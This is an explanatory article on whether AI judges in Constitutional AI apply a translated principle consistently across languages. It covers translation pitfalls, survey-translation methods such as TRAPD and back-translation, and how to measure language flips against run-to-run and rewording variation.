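# Do AI Judges Apply a Translated Constitution Principle the Same Way in Every Language?

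## How a written principle becomes a feedback label, and where language enters

Constitutional AI trains language models by rewarding answers according to a short written list of rules. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in 2022. The list is called the constitution, and each rule is a principle, phrased as an instruction such as "Choose the response that is less harmful". In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, usually tens of thousands of times. Constitutional AI gives much of that work to another language model, the AI judge, which reads a principle and marks the answer that follows it better. Developers use these marks, called feedback labels, to train the model that the public eventually uses.

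Anthropic wrote its principles in English. A developer elsewhere may want a Spanish or Korean version that local staff can read and amend. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that the public draft the principles, in which case they may exist in several languages from the start. Either way, one principle has two or more wordings. Does a judge produce the same labels when it reads the Spanish wording as when it reads the English one?

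### From principle to training data

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. In the first, a model answers a provocative request, uses a principle to criticise its own answer, and rewrites it. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. The feedback labels come from the second stage.

1. The model in training writes two responses to one request. Together they form a preference pair.
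2. Software draws one principle at random from the constitution (sixteen principles in the original experiments) and places it in a prompt with the request and the two responses, marked A and B.
3. The judge receives this prompt, which ends with "The answer is:". The software reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to A and to B as the next word, and rescales them so that they add up to 1.
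4. The developers train a separate preference model on these labels, until it can give any response a score that reflects what the judge would favour.
5. The model in training writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

A feedback label is usually a number, not just the letter A. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.15, the label for A is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Bai and colleagues found that such graded labels worked much better than zeros and ones. When they had the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by limiting the labels to the range from 0.40 to 0.60. A translated principle could change the training data without changing which response the judge prefers, for example by moving a label from 0.80 to 0.55. It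 could also move the label below 0.50, which would reverse the judge's choice.

The original experiments used sixteen principles to produce 182,831 comparisons, about 11,400 for each principle, and combined them with 135,296 comparisons that people had made for helpfulness. One badly translated verb in a principle would therefore affect thousands of labels. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) set out the longer list of principles that the company then used for its Claude models, again with one principle for each judgement. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026.

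The running example comes from Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, who built a procedure for turning general rules into principles. They start from an item ("The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data"), restate it for human readers ("The assistant should not disclose any personal information"), and then rewrite it for the judge:

> Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information.

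The rule has already changed, even though all three sentences are in English. The principle covers information about anyone, but the item covers users' data. A similar principle in Anthropic's list has yet another scope, favouring the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". Because that version compares amounts, it also works when both responses reveal something, whereas the running example, read literally, gives the judge no basis for choosing.

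A short judge prompt built around it could look like this:

> You will read a request and two responses to it. Decide which response follows the principle better.
>
> Principle: Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information.
>
> Request: My neighbour Marta is away and her parcel is outside my door. How can I reach her?
>
> Response A: Leave a note on her door, or ask the building manager to pass on a message.
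>
> Response B: Call her sister Elena on 555-0142. If nobody answers, Elena works at the pharmacy on Mill Street until six.
>
> Write one sentence of reasoning, then answer with A or B only.

The right answer is A, since B gives away a phone number and a workplace.

### Picking one of two, or scoring one

The same rule could also reach a judge as a scoring instruction, such as "Rate from 1 to 5 how well this response avoids disclosing personal information." The judge then sees one response and returns a score. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), which trained judge models on 72 languages, calls this point-wise judging, as opposed to pair-wise judging, and adds a binary form with only two possible verdicts. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a typical scoring set-up, in which the judge gets a request, a response, a reference answer and a rubric (a written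 scoring rule), and gives a mark from 1 to 5.

Language can affect scores and choices between responses differently. Suppose the Spanish wording makes a judge one point stricter. Every score drops by one, but the gap between two responses stays the same, and so does the choice between them. There is some evidence that such shifts occur. In exploratory checks, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that under English rubrics, English answers to Spanish requests often scored higher than Spanish answers, and that translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers. If two Spanish answers gain equally, the choice between them stays the same, but the choice between a Spanish and an English answer may change.

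When a judge picks between two responses that follow the principle about equally well, the label is near 0.50 and a very small change reverses it. Bai and colleagues' form of constitutional training relies on picks, so results about scores apply to it only in part, because average scores can change without changing which response wins.

### Four places where language enters

The judge prompt for Marta's parcel has parts that different people may write at different times, and each can be in its own language:

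- the principle, here the one sentence about personal information;
- the judge instructions, meaning the judge's role, the output format and the meaning of each verdict, together with any worked examples that precede the case;
- the judged text, which is the request and the two responses;
- the reasoning that the judge writes before its verdict.

*Beyond English* (2025) similarly divides prompts into instruction, context, examples and output, and treats whether to translate each part as a separate choice. Two languages and four parts give 16 combinations, and there are more if the request is in one language and a response in another. So "the judge works in Spanish" could describe many different setups.

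| What "the judge works in Spanish" may mean | Principle | Judge instructions | Judged text | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An English judge reads Spanish conversations | English | English | Spanish | English |
| Only the principle joins the conversation in Spanish | Spanish | English | Spanish | English |
| The whole prompt is Spanish, the reasoning is not | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | English |
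| Everything is Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish |
| A Spanish judge reads English conversations | Spanish | Spanish | English | Spanish |

Anugraha and colleagues compared three of these arrangements: English throughout except for the judged text, a fully translated prompt with English reasoning, and everything in the language of the judged text. For the third, they had to make the judge reason in the target language by using a system prompt and supplying the opening words of its reasoning in that language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) used one judge prompt entirely in Catalan and another that directs the judge to translate a Swahili text mentally into English and grade that English understanding, so the verdict rests on the judge's own paraphrase.

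The language of a judge's instructions can change its verdicts substantially. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o check whether AI-written software met a list of requirements. They translated the task text into Hindi, then gave the judge its own instructions in either Hindi or English. On average, it found 42.8% of the requirements satisfied with Hindi instructions and 23.2% with English ones. In Arabic the same change made almost no difference (23.7% against 24.1%). Each figure comes from 60 runs over 20 tasks, and the comparison measures the judge's leniency, not its accuracy. A developer could describe either Hindi set-up as "a Hindi judge", though one passed nearly twice as many requirements as the other.

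### The question, and why people expect the answer to be no

With the parts separated, the question is easy to state. Write J(p, n, x, r) for the verdict that a given judge returns when the principle is p, the judge instructions are n, the judged text is x and the language of reasoning is r. Keep the judge, n, x and r as they are, and replace the English principle with its Spanish translation. Does

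J(p_English, n, x, r) = J(p_Spanish, n, x, r)

hold for pair after pair? Where it fails, the result is a language flip. Judges also contradict themselves now and then when they receive the identical prompt twice, so only flips beyond that repeat-run disagreement count against the translation, and measures such as kappa and flip rates put numbers on the difference.

Few experiments hold everything else fixed in this way. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) comes close. It gave judges the same criteria in Korean and in English and kept the Korean support dialogues unchanged. But the judge instructions changed language along with the criteria, so the results show the joint effect of both. Anugraha and colleagues also changed the language of the instructions and rubric together, while Mahmood and colleagues changed the language of the instructions and kept the translated task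 text unchanged.

Most people would expect the language of the principle to make no difference. Someone who reads both English and Spanish treats the two versions as one rule, and Elena's phone number is personal information under either. If a bilingual clerk cleared a letter under the English privacy policy and blocked the same letter under the Spanish one, her employer would conclude that she had misread a policy or that the translation was faulty, not that the letter was acceptable only in English.

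A language model may label the same pair of responses differently when the principle is translated. It computes the probabilities of A and B from the exact text of the prompt, and the Spanish principle is different text. The labels will match to the extent that training has taught the model to treat the two versions alike, which has to be tested and may vary with the model, the language and the sentence. Wording may matter even within English. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that the odds of a judge's pick matching people's preferences were 27% higher under positively phrased principles than under negatively phrased ones. They compared different principles, not rewordings of a single one, so the result is only suggestive here, but the running example, with its "does not", is negatively phrased.

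### Consistency and correctness

A judge is consistent if it gives the same label whichever language version of the principle it reads, and correct if its label is the one the principle, properly understood, requires. As Han and Kim write, "Consistency is not accuracy". In the parcel example, a judge that picks A under the English principle and B under the Spanish one is inconsistent, and one of its labels must be wrong. If it picks B under both, it is consistent, but both labels are wrong.

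Inconsistency therefore implies a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. If a pair has a right answer and its two labels differ, exactly one label is wrong. If a judge's English and Spanish labels differ on 10% of pairs, its two error rates add up to at least 10%, so they average at least 5%. Full agreement between the versions, however, puts no limit on the errors they share.

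A judge can agree with itself across languages because it largely ignores the principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 test cases for ten principles, each with an intended answer, and ran them in both answer orders on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. With the matching principle in the prompt, the model picked the intended response 90.0% of the time. With a principle written for another case, it still did so 77.1% of the time. They attribute this mostly to principles that apply to one another's cases, which is plausible, but a model that simply favours the generally nicer response would produce a similar figure. For such a model, even a poor translation would leave most labels unchanged. High agreement between languages is therefore better evidence that a judge applies the principle consistently when the test includes pairs that only the principle can decide, such as a curt answer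 that protects Elena's number and a friendly one that reveals it.

Some pairs have no single right answer. If response A had mentioned "Marta's parcel", repeating a name that the user supplied, two careful people reading in the same language could disagree about whether it disclosed personal information. A flip on such a pair shows that the judge is unstable there, but not that it made a mistake.

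To test whether judges apply a principle correctly, people have to read the pairs and apply the principle themselves. Han and Kim used no human labels, so they can report how often judges' choices differ between Korean and English, but not which version the judges apply better. Human preferences gathered for other purposes are a poor substitute. In Kyrychenko and colleagues' data, choices made under a principle matched people's general preferences only 57.8% of the time on average. A judge could apply a privacy principle perfectly and still score low on this measure, because most conversations have nothing to do with privacy.

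## Translating a principle so that it asks the same thing

If the English and Spanish versions of a principle mean different things, a judge may follow both correctly and still label the same pair differently. The difference would then be the translator's mistake, not the judge's. So the wording needs checking before anyone counts language flips. A translation can change the rule even if it uses a dictionary equivalent for every word.

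### Fairness and privacy

Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) remark in *Global AI Ethics* that terms like "fairness" and "privacy" can mean different things in different places. They drew on more than 800 articles and books about the social effects of AI and related technologies, but did not measure these differences in meaning. Translators encounter these differences quickly.

The obvious French translation of "Choose the fairer response" is "Choisis la réponse la plus juste". "Juste" can mean correct as well as fair, and most French readers would take "une réponse juste" to mean a correct answer. A judge could then reward factual accuracy under a principle about even-handed treatment. "Équitable" avoids this, though it is closer to "equitable" than to the everyday English "fair".

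For "privacy" there are official texts to compare. The United Nations publishes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in all its official languages, and translations into more than 500 languages exist. Anthropic took several of its 2023 principles from the Declaration. Article 12 of the English text protects people against arbitrary interference with their "privacy". The French text has "vie privée" and the Spanish "vida privada", which both mean "private life". Elena's phone number clearly falls under either term. Her shifts at the pharmacy on Mill Street, where any customer can see her, arguably concern her privacy, but it is less clear that they belong to her private life.

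The drafters of the Declaration also had this problem. An early draft of Article 1 described human beings as endowed with reason. In June 1947 the Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, asked the drafting committee to add an idea that the meeting's summary record translates literally as "two-man-mindedness", and suggests could be "sympathy" or "consciousness of his fellow men" in English. Historians generally identify it as *ren*, a central Confucian virtue. The final article uses "reason and conscience", but conscience is a person's inner sense of right and wrong, while Chang's idea concerns attention to other people. The official Chinese text uses *liangxin*, the ordinary word for conscience, so his idea is missing there too.

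A translator who sees only the finished English sentence cannot know any of this. Where a principle borrows from the Declaration, the official wording in the target language is a sensible starting point, because readers may recognise it, but someone still has to write down what "privacy" covers in the principle. (Which version should count when two official texts differ is a separate question, and a later section deals with it.)

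### "Choose the safer response" in German

Suppose a constitution contains the principle "Choose the safer response", and a German translator writes "Wähle die sicherere Antwort". The translation is grammatical, and "sicher" is the first word a dictionary gives for "safe".

"Sicher" also means secure, as in "ein sicheres Passwort", and certain, as in "ich bin mir sicher" ("I am sure"). Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. Response A explains that the combination can cause bleeding, says that it cannot judge the user's case, and refers the user to a pharmacist. Response B says that one tablet is definitely fine. Under the English principle, the right label is A. In German, B is "sicherer" in one ordinary sense of the word, because it is more confident. The noun "answer" makes this reading more likely, because people often speak of being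 sure of an answer. A judge that reads the word this way rewards the overconfident medical advice that the developer wrote the principle to prevent.

A strong model will often infer the intended sense from the conversation, and how often a particular judge gets it wrong has to be tested. But if even a partial misreading leads the judge to give A a lower probability while still preferring it, the preference model learns a weaker preference against dangerous advice.

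Replacing the adjective only moves the problem. The German noun for harm, "Schaden", also covers damage to property, so a principle about the response that causes less "Schaden" could treat a dented car like a broken arm. It works better to name the harm that the response should avoid:

> Choose the response that is less likely to lead to someone suffering physical harm.
>
> Wähle die Antwort, die weniger wahrscheinlich dazu führt, dass jemand körperlich zu Schaden kommt.

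Here "körperlich" ("physically") restricts "Schaden" to bodily harm, and nothing in the sentence can refer to confidence.

The new wording leaves out financial loss, distress and help with a crime, which "safer" may also have been meant to cover. The developer has to decide which of these belong, and then list them or write further principles. The English version has to change as well, because otherwise it will be broader than the more specific German.

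Survey researchers call this two-sided rewriting decentering. In *Questionnaires in Translation*, Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998) explain that a team paraphrases the source sentence to remove whatever depends on one culture, translates the paraphrases, paraphrases again in the other language, and keeps the pair of sentences that match best. They doubt that this is practical across, say, twenty languages, and warn that the results can sound odd. The work seems manageable for a constitution in two or three languages.

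Other mismatches are harder to notice. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg point out that "nationality" overlaps with citizenship, ethnic membership and religion differently in different places. They report that in 1997 Russian Jews welcomed the removal of the "nationality" entry from new passports. The Russian word, *natsionalnost*, normally refers to ethnic origin, so a principle against discrimination by nationality would protect different people in Russian and in English. *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines for cross-national surveys, gives the example of the British English word "employees". One country's nearest equivalent covered only office staff, so the translators had to write "employees and workers". Translated with the nearest equivalent alone, a principle that protects employees' personal information could leave out factory workers.

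Sometimes the target language requires a choice that English leaves open. In German, "Choose" becomes the informal "Wähle" or the formal "Wählen Sie", and many nouns for people need a gender. If a principle covers how a response treats "a doctor", a masculine noun could lead some readers to apply it only to men.

### Negation, "should" and "must"

Translating the running example, "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information", into Spanish requires choosing the mood of the verb. "Elige la respuesta que no revela..." (indicative) presupposes that one of the responses reveals none. "Elige la respuesta que no revele..." (subjunctive) leaves open whether either does. The English sentence can be read both ways. If both responses reveal something, the indicative version rests on a false assumption and the subjunctive describes a response that doesn't exist, so a judge may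 guess differently with each. Wording that compares how much personal information the responses contain, as Anthropic's does, avoids the problem in both languages.

The object of the negated verb can also change meaning in translation. A Spanish translator may well write "datos personales", the term in European data-protection law, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Under that definition, even "Marta's parcel" contains personal data. "Información personal" has no such legal definition, so a reader is freer to ignore a first name the user supplied.

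Verbs of obligation cause trouble only where two languages divide their meanings differently, as English and German do. "The response must not disclose personal information" should become "Die Antwort darf keine persönlichen Informationen preisgeben". Using "muss" instead of "darf" would turn the prohibition into a permission, because "muss keine" means "does not have to disclose any". "Should" is less dangerous, but German has two verb forms for it: "soll" expresses what someone requires, whereas "sollte" is closer to a recommendation. Principles that begin with "Choose the response that..." mostly avoid the problem, since the imperative expresses the obligation. The problem remains in the longer rules from which developers derive principles, such as Kyrychenko and colleagues' item "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data".

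Negated rules can also be harder for a judge to apply, even when the translation is correct. Han and Kim measured this in Korean.

Writing the English principle plainly avoids some of these problems. *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure* (Metheney and Yehle, 2024) lists advice from earlier survey research: use sentences shorter than 16 words, the active voice, and specific rather than generic terms, repeat nouns instead of using pronouns, and avoid metaphors and colloquialisms. A principle that uses the word "safer" doesn't follow the advice about specific terms.

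### The procedure that cross-national surveys use

Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a survey cannot compare countries if respondents in each country answer a different question. Mohler and colleagues mention a 1985 questionnaire from the International Social Survey Programme in which the German version mistranslated a question about taking part in demonstrations. Austria had reused the German text, so the programme could not compare either country's answers to that question with those from other countries.

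Large surveys such as the European Social Survey now follow a team method called TRAPD, after its five steps. Janet Harkness and her colleagues developed it in the early 2000s, and guidelines by Mohler and colleagues describe it in detail. For a constitution, the method would work as follows.

1. **Translation.** Two people translate every principle independently and note their doubts. Both work from the original; a Catalan version made from the Spanish one would inherit its mistakes. One should be a professional translator and the other should know how a judge uses a principle. Speaking both languages is not enough, as Mohler and colleagues warn.
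2. **Review.** The translators and a reviewer go through the drafts sentence by sentence. They keep one version, combine the two or write a third. If one translator has "sicherere" and the other "ungefährlichere" ("less dangerous"), the difference alone tells them that "safer" needs discussion.
3. **Adjudication.** One person settles what remains open and approves the text, preferably on a later day.
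4. **Pretesting.** In a survey, a small group answers the draft questionnaire. For a principle, German speakers who have never seen the English version could explain the German one in their own words and apply it to several preference pairs. The judge then gets pairs of its own, which is the subject of the next section.
5. **Documentation.** Behr and colleagues (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, separate the instructions that translators received, the method they followed, and the final text with comments on problems. An entry saying that the team rejected "sicherere", and why, stops a later editor from putting it back.

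For long questionnaires, Mohler and colleagues allow experienced teams to divide the text between translators. Sixteen principles fit on a page, so producing two full translations takes little work.

The instructions in step 5 matter because, as Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg point out, a sentence has no single fixed meaning apart from its use, and translators who aren't told the intended meaning supply their own. Each principle therefore needs a short note on what it is meant to prevent and what it covers, with one or two borderline cases. Unlike a survey question such as "How satisfied are you with your life?", many preference pairs have a correct answer, so the note can include cases with their intended labels for readers of either version to try.

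Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg also describe advance translation, in which a team translates the questionnaire while the original is still a draft, because some problems in the source become visible only when someone tries to translate it. Survey researchers often cannot fix these problems because they repeat old questions to keep results comparable over time, but a developer writing a new constitution can change the English.

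### What back-translation misses

The more familiar check is back-translation. A second translator who has not seen the original translates the text back into the original language, and someone compares the result with the original. The method is appealing because it seems to let a manager who reads no German check a German text. It is still common. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), a bilingual researcher translated a twelve-item questionnaire into Spanish, and an outside academic unfamiliar with the questionnaire translated it back.

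Back-translation could easily miss the problem in the German principle. A competent translator would probably render "Wähle die sicherere Antwort" as "Choose the safer answer", which matches the original almost word for word because "safer" is a correct translation of "sicherere". The other reading exists only in the German, which the check does not examine. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg compare back-translation to a "primitive metal detector", which picks up some things, misses many, and cannot identify what it has found. Citing earlier work, they add that a good back-translator may quietly repair a flawed text, which can hide the first translator's mistakes.

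In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr (2017) checked back-translation against the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same back-translations with the original, they did not flag the same problems. Back-translation also missed many flaws that native speakers found by reading the actual translations, and it raised a number of false alarms. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of a missed flaw and an example of a false alarm.

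| English original | Back-translation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| charities (e.g. fundraising, campaigning) | election campaigning | It exposed a real error: the German had "Wahlkampf", an election campaign |
| downhearted and depressed | low and depressed | It hid a real error: the German had "depressiv", which suggests the illness rather than a low mood |
| a club, society or an association | an association, a collective or a federation | It raised a false alarm |

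The "depressiv" case is the closest to "sicherere". In both, one English word has two German senses or counterparts, and the difference is lost when the German is translated back into English.

This evidence shows that back-translation is weak as the only check. There is less evidence that TRAPD is the better procedure overall. Behr and Hanke called TRAPD good practice, but in the same talk they lamented the lack of data comparing it with back-translation, which they planned to collect. They did list a 2015 experiment by Epstein and colleagues on a health questionnaire, and the paper's title reports that an expert committee added value and back-translation did not. Translators of a constitution can use both methods. Back-translation takes almost no work when a model does it, and it will catch a clear error such as "muss keine".

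### Language models as translators

Mohler and colleagues advised against machine translation of survey questions in 2016, but models have improved a lot since then. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini translate 26 survey questions, with their answer options and instructions (268 sentences), from English into German. Experts had picked these questions because they were hard for both people and machines to translate. The output was mostly close to the version a human team produced using the first steps of TRAPD, and it was closest when the prompt included four examples of earlier survey translations.

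The mistakes were easy to miss in a quick reading. The human team used "äußerst" for "extremely" in "extremely important", but the model kept writing "extrem", which in German often suggests something radical or excessive. The model also used only masculine job titles, and some of its phrases followed English word order. The same mistranslation of "extremely" could appear in an AI judge's scoring scale that runs from "not harmful" to "extremely harmful".

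Five German-speaking survey specialists then compared the two versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the human version for most items and the model's for five of the 26, but agreed with one another only slightly (a kappa of 0.18). Sorato and Zavala-Rojas take the disagreement as a sign that the model's translations were mostly of human quality. It also suggests that polling specialists does little to settle questions of wording, which is a reason to have them discuss it. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and current ones probably make fewer of these errors, though we can't tell from this experiment how many fewer.

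Two good translations of the same text can differ in ways that affect a model's answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on official and machine-translated versions of the 62 statements in the Political Compass, a political questionnaire. The wording of 55 statements differed between the two Spanish versions. The overall pattern of answers was similar, with the models' average answers to each statement correlating at about 0.95 between versions in both Spanish and French. But estimates for individual models on a single political axis still shifted with the choice of translation. So when English and Spanish labels differ, part of the difference may come from the developer's choice of Spanish wording.

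*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* compared judge models on a machine-translated set of 500 scoring cases in Spanish and Basque, before and after professional translators corrected it. The corrections did not systematically change how the judges compared with one another, so machine translation seems good enough for finding out which of several judges is best. This is weaker evidence that a translated principle can go unchecked, because errors in 500 separate cases partly cancel out, whereas an error in one principle affects every label produced with it.

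Recent survey work with models and human translators differs mainly in the stage at which people are involved. *RealityTest* (2026) used models to translate its survey materials. An author fluent in French found that the first drafts had lost the conversational tone, so the team gave the model a separate instruction for each type of text. The team also back-translated everything in a separate run that had no access to the original. That prevents copying, but a model that translates "safer" as "sicherere" will probably translate it back as "safer" even if its meaning has shifted. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used human translators for survey questions in Asian languages, and gave some questions to more than one translator to measure agreement (a kappa of 0.82).

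*The Alignment Veto* (2025) gave its reviewers four questions about each translated survey item: whether it keeps the full meaning, whether a native speaker would put it that way, whether people would respond to it as they would to the English, and whether culturally loaded terms have the best available equivalent. For a principle, the third question becomes whether a reader would choose the same response from each pair as they would with the English version. "Sicherere" might pass the other three questions and still fail this one.

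Models may be most useful before translation begins. Metheney and Yehle gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 282 survey questions and asked for up to five aspects of each that would be hard to translate, in some runs specifically for Spain or mainland China. Their answers included concepts that people understand inconsistently, problems of formality and sensitivity, and ideas with no counterpart in the target culture. A developer could ask the same question about every English principle and every target language in an afternoon. Asking for several difficulties per sentence will produce some trivial ones, so a person who reads German still has to recognise that the one about "sicher" matters.

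## Testing whether two language versions give the same labels

After translators approve a Spanish principle, the developer still has to test whether the judge applies it the same way as the English one. The judge labels the same preference pairs under both versions, and the developer counts the pairs whose labels differ. This doesn't require knowing which labels are correct. Labels also differ for reasons unrelated to language, so most of the work is controlling for them.

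### Four runs on the same pairs

Suppose the developer has 1,000 preference pairs in English and a Spanish translation of each. The judge labels every pair in four set-ups, all with the judge instructions and reasoning in English.

| Run | Principle | Judged text |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | English | English |
| Principle only | Spanish | English |
| Text only | English | Spanish |
| Both | Spanish | Spanish |

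Comparing "principle only" with the baseline measures the effect of the principle's language, and comparing "text only" with the baseline measures the effect of the judged text's language. The "both" run is necessary because the two effects may not be additive. With only two possible labels, a pair that flips under either change alone may return to its original label when both change. Han and Kim saw a related interaction, in which Korean criteria lowered agreement between judges more for English dialogues than for Korean ones. A developer whose users write in Spanish should also compare "both" with "text only", because the judged text will be in Spanish and the developer can choose only the language of the principle.

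The "Principle only" run is the easiest to prepare because only one sentence needs translating. The runs with Spanish judged text require translating 1,000 requests and 2,000 responses, and a translator may improve a bad response without noticing. If response B misstates a fact and the Spanish version corrects it, a different label is reasonable. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four judges compare 419 pairs in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two, and told the translation model to preserve every error. Software then flagged 19 items whose translations had empty fields, were much shorter than the originals or had gained or lost numbers. Without those items, the flip rates fell by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, so obvious translation faults explain little of the result. But these checks cannot detect changes in meaning, and Yin had no bilingual reader validate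 the translations.

Machine translation can also add stray text. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which evaluates AI agents in several languages, reports that its translation model copied part of its own instructions into about 2% of the translated cases. In the affected cases they checked, reviewers found no verdict that differed from the English one.

The choice of pairs strongly affects the result, because a judge's label rarely flips on a pair with an obvious winner. Part of the set should come from the developer's ordinary training data, so that the flip rate describes real labels. The rest should be pairs that only the principle can decide. Han and Kim's boundary cases are a useful model. Within one criterion, they kept the helper's side of the dialogue fixed and changed a single sentence by the client. For the parcel example, a developer could write two responses that are identical except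 that one includes Elena's phone number. The developer should report the two kinds of pair in separate columns, because a flip rate on constructed pairs does not show how many training labels would change.

### What else can change a label

A judge may change its label even when the prompt stays the same. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, sent 29 pairs of similarly good responses to two small OpenAI models, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the figures were 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yin also used temperature 0 but did not rerun identical prompts. One of Yin's judges was GPT-4.1 mini, so ordinary variation probably accounts for some of its flips.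 It is hard to tell how many, because Yagubyan chose close pairs, and verdicts on an ordinary set would vary less.

The control is to run every set-up twice and count how often the two labels differ. This should be done in both languages, because the judge may be less stable when it reads Spanish. Published figures can't replace this control because they vary too much between models and tasks. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three identical runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses. By contrast, when Han and Kim repeated some prompts three times, five of their six judges were close to constant.

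Yagubyan's flip rate is not directly comparable to a language flip rate, because it is the share of runs that disagree with the majority, whereas a language flip is a disagreement between two runs. If a judge picks A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, its flip rate in Yagubyan's sense is 10%, but two runs chosen at random will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A language flip rate should be compared with the 18%.

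Some flips come from any change in wording, even within one language. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates inconsistency under repetition, which comes from how the model picks its output, from inconsistency under rewording, which comes from the prompt. To measure the second, the developer rewords the English principle without changing its meaning, for example as "Pick the response that reveals no personal information", and runs the English pairs again. If the English rewording flips 9% of labels and the Spanish translation flips 10%, the flips have little to do with Spanish and come mostly from the judge's sensitivity to phrasing. A developer who works only in English has almost the same problem.

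This control can change the conclusion. When Yagubyan gave the judges a second prompt template with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, and the new template also added step-by-step instructions, so it was not a pure rewording. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated and reworded the judged text. Six judges assessed the safety of AI-written advice in English, in five translations and in ten English rewrites. On several criteria, judges were less consistent across the English rewrites than across the six languages. However, some rewrites were more enthusiastic or more hedged, which could reasonably change a safety verdict. Rewordings used as a control should keep the tone and the amount of hedging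 the same.

A second Spanish translation, made by someone who has not seen the first, helps separate the effect of the language from the effect of one translator's choices. Suppose the first translation changes 10% of the labels produced with the English version, the second changes 5%, and the two Spanish versions differ from each other on 8%. Much of the 10% then comes from the first translation's wording, and the team can examine the pairs on which the Spanish versions disagree. If both translations change about 10% of labels, mostly on the same pairs, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as how the judge processes Spanish or an ambiguity in the English that both translators resolved the same way.

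Judges may also favour whichever response comes first, and the strength of this bias can vary by language. On average, Yin's four judges changed their pick in 12.1% of English items when the two responses swapped places, compared with 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in the mixture. Swapping two English responses therefore changed about as many verdicts as translating them, which flipped 11.1% to 14.4% depending on the judge. If a test always shows the responses in one order, a stronger bias towards the first response in Spanish will look like a different reading of the principle. To avoid this, a test can present every pair in both orders and average the two probabilities for each response.

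Running each of the four set-ups twice in both orders takes 16 judgements per pair. Testing the reworded principle and the second translation on English text, each in both orders, adds four per pair, for a total of 20,000 judgements on 1,000 pairs. Yin's 13,408 judgements were cheap enough for a small research project.

### Asking people who read both languages

These controls cannot show whether a flip is the judge's mistake or a correct reading of two versions that differ in meaning. Finding out requires bilingual people to apply the principle to a sample of pairs themselves.

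Each reader sees a given pair under only one version, chosen at random, because someone who has just labelled it under the English principle will tend to repeat the answer. The sample should include both pairs where the judge flipped and pairs where it did not, and the readers should not know which are which. The developer then compares the rate of disagreement between English-version and Spanish-version readers to the rate between two readers of the English version.

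- If the two rates are about the same, people take the versions to mean the same thing, and the flips are the judge's errors or close calls.
- If readers of different versions disagree more, and on the same pairs as the judge, the judge may be reading both versions correctly. The translators then have to go back to the wording.

The readers' choices also show which of two conflicting labels was right. On the unflipped pairs, they can reveal mistakes the judge makes in both languages.

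Instead of collecting new human labels in each language, *OmnilingualGAIA2* used the majority verdict of people who had read the English case as the reference for the same case in ten other languages. Since a faithful translation should not change the correct verdict, any drop in the judge's agreement with that reference must then come from translation. This is reasonable when only the case is in another language and its translation is good. When the principle is translated, the test also has to establish whether that translation is faithful. The benchmark calculated agreement only on the 153 cases that the AI judge decided, leaving out those settled by fixed rules, which would have agreed automatically in every language. A preference set may also contain pairs that would agree automatically, such as those with two identical responses.

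Researchers often have people check an AI judge, but not in every language they use it in. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges across several languages or in languages with little training data. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. One of these teams built a judge to evaluate dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where its reliability was least in doubt.

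### Flip rate, kappa and alpha

The flip rate is the number of pairs whose label differs between two runs, divided by the number of pairs. Agreement is 100% minus the flip rate. If the judge can also answer "tie", the developer has to decide whether a change from A to a tie counts as a flip. Yin counted it.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. Two judges who both pick A nine times out of ten will agree often even if neither reads the responses. The formula is

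κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each version yields each label. To find p_e, multiply the two versions' shares of the first label, do the same for the second label, and add the results.

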